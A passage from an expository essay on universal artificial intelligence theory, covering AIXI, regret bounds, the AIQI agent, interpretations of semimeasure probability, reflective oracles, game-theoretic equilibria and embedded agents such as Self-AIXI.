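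On the method reading, the weight measures trust in a method and depends on the method's record. The two hypotheses in the example have the same record after any number of turns with A, and neither has a record with B. We can still average their forecasts for B, but the regret bound no longer gives us a reason to rely on the average. To prefer one forecast for B, we need a reason to think B would turn out that way, and this seems to be a belief about the environment.

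Writers on AIXI usually describe it in these terms. *From AGI to ASI*, for instance, says that AIXI uses the mixture as a "world model" for planning. Hutter found assumptions about prediction strategies philosophically less demanding than assumptions about environments, but in 2003 he doubted that anyone could extend prediction with expert advice to active agents in a way that would match AIXI. He thought that if no one could, this would show that we need the assumption behind Occam's razor.

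The world reading explains what the agent's weights for untried actions mean, but it doesn't make them reliable. An agent with the dogmatic prior has consistent beliefs and updates them correctly, yet never learns that other policies are better. A defender of the method reading can fairly reply that neither reading provides a guarantee about B. The method reading can also give the agent a forecast, because a method can take an action as input and predict what would follow.

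### Guarantees for methods that act

Supporters of the method reading could look for a better definition of regret. Ordinary regret treats events as unaffected by our actions. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* gives an example where this is misleading. One expert always recommends one action, and a second expert always recommends another. We lose nothing as long as we stick to one action, but once we have tried both, we lose 1 on every later turn, whichever action we take. Either expert's action would also lose 1 on each of those turns, so our ordinary regret stays low, even though we would have lost nothing by following either expert from the start.

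*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) instead proposes *policy regret*, which compares our loss with what we would have lost if we had followed the other policy from the start and the environment had reacted to it. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that in some environments, any sequence of actions that keeps the average of one kind of regret close to zero makes the total of the other grow in proportion to the number of turns.

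That paper's definition assumes that the environment's reactions depend only on a fixed number of recent actions, so an agent can try an action and its effects will eventually wear off. This excludes the example with A and B, where a single action has permanent effects. Policy regret also depends on how the environment would have reacted to actions that nobody took. Someone who uses this measure can still treat every hypothesis as a method, but must accept that there are facts about what untried actions would have led to.

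Kim and Lee (2026) give a more ambitious answer in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, AIQI, uses a pool of *return-predictors* instead of hypotheses about environments. Each return-predictor takes the history and a possible action and gives probabilities for the agent's total reward over the next H turns, with later rewards counting for less. AIQI averages these forecasts using weights that it updates by Bayes's rule, and usually takes the action with the highest expected total. With a small probability τ, it picks an action at random.

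The agent learns the true total only H turns later, so it can't check a forecast before it has to make the next one. Kim and Lee therefore use at least H separate pools and consult them in rotation. By the time the agent returns to a pool, it knows how accurate that pool's last forecast was.

For any ε, suitable settings provably bring AIQI's expected reward within ε of the best possible from its current position, and keep it there. This assumes that the pool includes the true probabilities of AIQI's future rewards, which depend on its own behaviour. The proof shows that an agent can have a strong guarantee without any hypothesis that describes a world. This is probably the best evidence available to a defender of the method reading.

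The random actions are essential because they give the agent data on every action. In one setting that the theorem allows, the agent picks a random action once in 10,000 turns, so with two actions it would take B at random about once in 20,000 turns. If the environment is the good one, the agent eventually discovers the large reward that AIXI might never find. In the bad one, it loses everything but is still optimal by the theorem's definition, since no policy can do better after that loss.

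AIQI also learns less from experience generated by someone else's behaviour. Suppose door X gives a reward of 0.4, while door Y leads to a room with two levers, one giving a reward of 1 and the other giving nothing. The agent has watched someone go through both doors many times but pull the good lever only one time in ten. A return-predictor that fits this record values door Y at 0.1, so AIQI prefers X. An agent with a model of the environment can work out that it should go through Y and pull the good lever.

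Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in such cases, even where some policy would learn to act optimally from the same data. Hutter showed earlier that AIXI succeeds whenever some policy can. A model of the environment is therefore useful when an agent can't experiment itself or when experiments are too dangerous.

### Missing probability as death

The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1, as M's forecasts do. If we only want forecasts, we can ignore the shortfall or rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. But an agent that maximises expected reward has to assign a value to the missing probability, and leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero.

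In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the environment returns no percept, the agent can't act again, because its policy chooses actions only after a percept. They prove that this is equivalent to entering an inescapable state where every reward is 0. This interpretation fits the world reading, because a semimeasure then literally describes a world that might end or stop responding to the agent.

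Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent should do, but here it can, because the value of death stays at 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, those that were below 1 become negative. When every reward is negative, the same agent seeks death if it can.

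Surviving also makes the agent believe its environment is safer. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 10% on every turn, and compare it with a version that gives the same percepts but never kills. Each turn the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the dangerous version by 0.9, so after 50 turns they have fallen by a factor of about 194. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives, its estimate of its chance of dying from the actions it takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk. The agent can never observe its own death, which would be the only evidence against the safe version.

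But AIXI can keep believing that an untried action would kill it. If it always walks away from a cliff, the environments in which the fall is fatal and those in which it is harmless keep their relative weights. As with action B, only stepping off could change those weights.

It is less clear that M's missing probability is a sensible estimate of anybody's chance of dying. Wood and colleagues proved a lower bound on the probability M loses after n bits. The bound is higher when n has a short description, so it is higher at 2^20 than at most numbers of similar size. Real dangers don't usually follow this pattern. Leike and Hutter write that nothing depends on the interpretation and call semimeasures "primarily a technical trick".

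### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) find no strong arguments that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death. They describe an alternative that fits the reading of hypotheses as prediction methods, and cite Sterkenburg for the distinction. On this reading, a program in the pool may stop producing forecasts, but that is not evidence about whether the agent will survive.

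On this view, we don't know how to divide the missing probability among the possible outcomes. Wyeth and Hutter represent this ignorance with a *credal set*, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. To choose actions under this uncertainty, they examine the *Choquet integral*, which here equals the lowest expected utility given by any distribution in the set.

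Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one worth 10 with probability 0.5 and one worth 4 with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is missing. If we treat it as death with a value of zero, the action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2. If we assign it to the worse outcome, as the Choquet integral does, we add 0.2 × 4 and get 7.0. We can also *normalise* the probabilities by dividing each by their total of 0.8, which gives 6.2/0.8 = 7.75.

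The choice matters if the agent could instead have a guaranteed utility of 6.5. The last column of the table shows the result of subtracting 10 from every utility, including the guaranteed one.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Value of the action | Value after subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 6.2 | −1.8 |
| The worse outcome | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| Normalised | 7.75 | −2.25 |
| Guaranteed option, for comparison | 6.5 | −3.5 |

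An agent that treats the missing probability as death prefers the guaranteed option before the subtraction and the risky action after it. Under the other two treatments, the agent prefers the risky action both times.

Repeated choices can make the difference larger. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, half the remaining probability goes missing before it gets the reward. Rewards on successive turns are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, each missing reward counts as 1, the minimum, and always taking action 2 is worth 4/3. Normalising raises this to 2.

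Martin and colleagues normalise at every step, as Solomonoff did. On the method reading, this means using only the programs that still produce forecasts. Wyeth and Hutter see no single correct way to redistribute the missing probability, and no known way gives a result that we can approximate from below. With the Choquet integral, however, we can approximate the agent's expected utility from below if the utilities are non-negative, vary continuously with the history and can themselves be approximated from below. We often can't do this if we interpret missing probability as death and allow negative rewards.

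Any of these treatments can lead to bad decisions if it rests on the wrong interpretation. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 with probability 1%, and the other 99% of the probability is missing. An agent that normalises values the action at 1 and prefers it to a guaranteed 0.9. This would be reasonable if some programs had just stopped forecasting, but disastrous if the 99% was a real chance of death. An agent that treats all missing probability as death may avoid a harmless action only because many programs produce no forecast for it.

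Assuming the worst is a compromise, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They suggest that a philosophically justified way to normalise might be better, but they don't have one.

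## Environments that contain agents as capable as the predictor

An AIXI agent can learn about any environment on its list, but no environment on the list contains another AIXI agent or the agent itself. The mixture the agent uses is lower semicomputable, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the choices it makes with that mixture are not. (With an infinite lifetime, they are not even limit computable, although choices within any fixed margin of the best are.) To simulate a world containing an AIXI agent, a program would have to compute those choices, which no program can do.

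### The grain-of-truth condition

Game theorists had already studied a version of this problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat one game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes's rule and always plays a best response to those beliefs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium no player could gain more than ε that way. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

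*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a property of a class of strategies. Whatever strategies from the class the other players use, each player's beliefs must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the actual game, and some best response to those beliefs must also be in the class.

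The second condition is hard to meet. Kalai and Lehrer's own example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. For each round t, the class contains the strategy of cooperating until round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defecting forever. It also contains the strategy of never defecting first. A player who expects the other to defect in round 10 may do best to defect in round 9, and that strategy is in the class too. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the class no longer contains the best response.

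Adding the missing best response to the class may not be enough, because the other player must then consider it too. This changes that player's beliefs and perhaps their best response, and the new best response may also be missing. We need a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs over its own members.

### Two AIXI agents at matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both players are simplified AIXI agents that know the rules, try to win only the current round, and use a universal prior to predict each other's choices. The matcher shows the side it expects from its opponent, and the mismatcher shows the opposite of the side it expects.

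The matcher and the mismatcher cannot both predict each other well. If each gave the other's actual choice a probability above one half, the matcher would show the same side as the mismatcher and the mismatcher would show the opposite side, which is impossible. So in every round, at least one of them gives the other's choice a probability of one half or less and loses at least 1 bit. Over a million rounds, one of them must lose at least 500,000 bits. That agent would have lost at most 1,000 bits if a 1,000-bit program could have worked out its opponent's choices from the record of the game.

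If the game goes on forever, at least one agent makes infinitely many such forecasts, so no program on its list reproduces its opponent's behaviour. The convergence theorem is still true, but it assumes that the source of the data is on the list, so it doesn't apply to this agent.

The regret bound does apply, so the agent's total loss is never much more than it would be if it always gave heads a probability of 1/2. The agent can also exploit simple habits in its opponent. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, the (n + 1)/(t + 2) rule loses about 0.88 bits per round, and the agent's total loss exceeds the rule's by at most a constant.

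But the pool doesn't contain the opponent's own method, so no theorem limits the matcher's regret against a predictor that uses that method. Suppose the mismatcher knows the matcher's forecasts and, like the adversary in Dai's contest, always shows the side the matcher considers less likely. The matcher then loses every round, although someone tossing a coin would win half the time, and its regret against such a predictor grows forever.

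### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a larger class of hypotheses in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A halting oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use it, so each new class of programs needs a stronger oracle. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle.

Each machine reads a string, may toss coins and consult the oracle, and then prints 0 or 1. We can ask the oracle whether a given machine prints 1 with probability above some threshold p. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

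This last rule prevents a contradiction. For example, a machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The table shows what happens under different oracle answers.

| Oracle's probability of answering yes | Machine's probability of printing 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | No |
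| 70% | 30% | No |
| 50% | 50% | Either, at random |
| 20% | 80% | Yes |
| 0% | 100% | Yes |

Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin toss. If the machine used a threshold of 70% instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time, and the machine would print 1 with probability exactly 70%.

Suppose a machine prints 1 with a probability of 30%, prints 0 with a probability of 50%, and otherwise runs forever without printing anything. The oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some number between 30% and 50%. This divides the missing 20% between the two bits, so their probabilities sum to 1 and every machine now gives a measure. We can find the number by asking the oracle questions that repeatedly halve the range of possible values. Ten questions narrow it down to within about a thousandth, without running the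 machine.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues later found a limit-computable reflective oracle. Their procedure chooses approximate answers to the first k questions, runs the machines for k steps to look for contradictions, then moves on to k + 1. If it can't continue, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each answer eventually stops changing, but we can't tell when it has. They also prove that reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem, because the random answers obscure too much information.

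### A predictor on its own list

We can form a mixture over all machines that use one reflective oracle. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, by Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor (2015), extended reflective oracles to sequential decisions, as Wyeth and colleagues describe. The paper's proof that the mixture belongs to its own class requires weights that a program can calculate to any precision, so it does not cover Solomonoff's weights, 2^-K, which can only be approximated from below.

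Leike and colleagues, and later Wyeth and colleagues, also handle those weights. Wyeth and colleagues construct a machine that has access to its own code and queries the oracle for the probability the machine gave to the data so far. This fixes the denominator of the forecast, which was the obstacle for ordinary M, so the machine only has to approximate the numerator from below. The definition isn't circular, because the machine never queries the forecast it is still computing. The oracle fills in any missing probability, and the resulting predictor belongs to the class and dominates every member of it.

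Such a predictor escapes Putnam's diagonal argument. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about the predictor's next forecast and prints the less likely bit. This machine is in the class, so the convergence theorem applies to it. Whenever the forecast probability of a 1 differs from one half, the machine is certain to print the less likely bit, so the forecast is off by more than 0.5. If the machine has a complexity of 100, the expected number of such errors is at most about 139. After the last one, the forecast is always exactly one half, and the oracle's random answer determines the bit.

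The same approach works for actions. Suppose an agent values heads at V and tails at W, both between 0 and 1. It sets up a machine that prints 1 with probability (V − W + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. If V is 0.6 and W is 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the agent shows heads. If the values are equal, the oracle breaks the tie, possibly at random.

Leike and colleagues use this to prove that every environment in the class has an optimal policy that is computable with the oracle. If we can approximate a prior over the class from below, the policy that maximises expected reward under the mixture is also computable with the oracle. The class therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents with equally broad beliefs. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for several agents.

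### From accurate beliefs to equilibrium

Wyeth and colleagues argue that the 2016 paper never fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Their result applies to any computable game that repeats forever, provided each player uses the dominant mixture as their belief about every other player and plays a best response that is computable with the oracle. For every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players need to know the rules and see each other's actions, but they don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

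In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time, though neither is trying to be unpredictable. As long as one option seems better, a player chooses it with certainty, and the opponent can learn to exploit this. Play is stable only when both options seem exactly equally good to each player, and the oracle then breaks the tie at random.

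This randomness also explains why earlier impossibility results don't apply. John Nachbar's result requires that for any randomising strategy in the class, there is also a deterministic one that only takes actions the first takes with at least some fixed probability. The new class doesn't meet this requirement, because one of its strategies uses the oracle in round t to find what the t-th machine on the list would do, then does the opposite, so every deterministic machine acts differently from it in some round. Dean Foster and Peyton Young obtained their result by adding random amounts to the payoffs, which makes exact ties vanishingly unlikely. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class doesn't allow payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two actions have exactly equal values.

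If the players don't know the game, including each other among their hypotheses doesn't guarantee that they play well. Leike and colleagues return to matching pennies with dogmatic priors, under which each agent expects a reward of 0 forever if it departs from a fixed policy. The matcher plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. The mismatcher could win every round by playing the reverse of the matcher's pattern, but it never tries because it expects to get nothing if it departs from its policy.

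Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the agents explore. If every agent uses it, then in any computable game and for any ε > 0, the probability that an agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The policies are limit computable. But Wyeth and colleagues' proof requires prior weights that add up to 1 and that a machine with the oracle can calculate to any precision, so it doesn't cover Solomonoff's weights. The agents don't learn what would have happened after actions they never took.

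All these theorems assume that the players use the same reflective oracle. Different reflective oracles can fill in missing probability differently, so two players with separate oracles might not have each other's strategies on their lists. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle for people in general, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes reflective AIXI as an excellent approach to agents inside their environments, but calls its unlimited computation a serious limitation, partly because it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

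### What the method reading gains

A predictor that belongs to its own class also has a stronger regret bound. Kusum (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the class contains every method that a program can build from the predictor's own forecasts. On any sequence, such a method can beat the predictor by at most the length of that program plus a constant.

This fixes a failure of M. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that someone who uses M's forecasts to choose the odd bits can keep M from ever fully learning the rule for the even bits, though Solomonoff's rescaled version of M does learn it. The natural competitor to M copies its forecasts for the odd bits and predicts a repeat with certainty for the even bits. But M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable,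 so this competitor need not be in M's pool. The reflective pool does contain the corresponding competitor, which has the same loss as the predictor on every odd bit. The predictor's total loss on the even bits is therefore bounded, and its forecasts for them approach certainty.

The predictor's forecasts also have to match observed frequencies. Suppose a 1 comes up only 60% of the time when the predictor gives it a probability of about 70%. A method that lowers those forecasts to 60% gains about 0.033 bits each time. If the instructions and the constant come to 50 bits, the bound allows at most about 1,500 such forecasts. Kusum proves a general version of this result for every sequence, whatever its source, as long as the predictor keeps making forecasts in the range.

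### Agents that predict their own actions

An AIXI agent plans its future actions, so it doesn't need to predict them. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as it expects to behave. It takes the action with the highest estimate. A chess player does something similar when she compares moves by how well she usually does from the resulting positions.

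Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's. They assume that the agent's real policy is one of the policies it considers, but they don't give a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. The argument also needs a condition on how the agent behaves after histories that its own policy would not produce, and they note that nobody has shown this condition to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes. Kim and Lee avoid these assumptions by adding occasional random actions, as they do for AIQI, and prove that the agent's expected reward comes within ε of the best possible.

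Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a *universe* λ, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent's mixture over universes, ρ, is updated after both. When the agent takes action a after history h, the weight of each universe becomes

w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

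This is the same rule we used for pooled predictors, except that the agent's own behaviour now counts as data. The agent ignores ρ's forecasts of its own actions and uses ρ's forecasts of the percepts that follow each action. It then picks an *embedded best response*, the policy with the highest expected reward under those percept forecasts. The forecasts are defined only if ρ gives every possible history and next action a positive probability, a condition the paper calls a *grain of uncertainty*. It is enough for the hypotheses to include one universe in which everything happens at random.

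The agent can now learn something about other agents from its own choice. Suppose it plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent assigns 45% probability to universes in which both cooperate, 45% to universes in which both defect, and 5% to each of the other two outcomes. If it cooperates, the probability that the other agent cooperates rises to 90%, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it defects, that probability falls to 10% and its expected payoff is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

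This is *evidential* reasoning, which treats an action as evidence about everything connected with it. A *causal* reasoner wouldn't update on its own choice, so it would assign a 50% chance to the other agent cooperating, whichever action it chose. Cooperating would then be worth 1.5 and defecting 3. The paper adopts the evidential rule because it allows new ways to reach cooperation and because current AI prediction models already produce such conditional probabilities. Neither reason shows that the evidential rule is right, and a causal reasoner could use the same mixture over universes.

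The paper proves that a universal prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. Suppose the agent's program takes 300 bits and the instruction "use the same program again" takes 20. Describing a universe with a copy of the agent then takes 280 fewer bits than describing a similar universe with a particular unrelated agent whose program is equally long, so the prior makes the copy much more likely. But there may be an enormous number of unrelated agents, and their combined probability may exceed the copy's, so the agent may still need evidence before it should expect to meet a copy.

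If the true universe has a positive weight, the agents' forecasts converge and their behaviour approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is within ε of a best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs could still be wrong about actions the agent hardly ever takes. The paper also defines an *embedded equilibrium*, in which agents respond to the actual similarities between them, but convergence to it requires further conditions.

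The agents have a grain of truth only if the mixture over universes covers universes in which other agents use the same kind of mixture. Ordinary M doesn't cover these universes, even if we apply it to a joint record of actions and percepts, because the resulting agent's own behaviour is not lower semicomputable. The paper extends reflective oracles to universes and proves that there is a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that programs in its own class can use.

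### Worlds made of predictors

These constructions mainly extend the world reading. The theorems about equilibrium depend on a grain of truth, which is a condition on the process that actually produces the data. On the world reading, M leaves out worlds that contain agents like the one using it, and the reflective class includes many of those worlds.

Reflective oracles help the reading of hypotheses as prediction methods just as much. The objection to calling M the best possible method was that its forecasts fell outside any natural class of methods of which it could be the best. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is one of the methods in the pool. This doesn't give us a method we can use, since Putnam's argument still applies to any program that approximates the oracle.

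The two readings differ less when the data come from other agents. Schervish's remark that nature need not share the limits of statisticians is much less persuasive when we are predicting statisticians. If we assume that every possible prediction method is computable with a certain oracle, that assumption also applies to the methods the other agents use. But we still need a separate assumption about the game they play, and the claim that they all share one oracle is a claim about the world.

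Kusum's competitor for the even-numbered bits is harder to interpret as a possible world. It predicts the even bits from the process that generates them and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits. This makes sense as a prediction method. It can also be described as a world in which the odd bits occur with whatever probabilities our predictor gives them, but nobody has any reason to believe that such a world exists, and the proof works whether or not it does.
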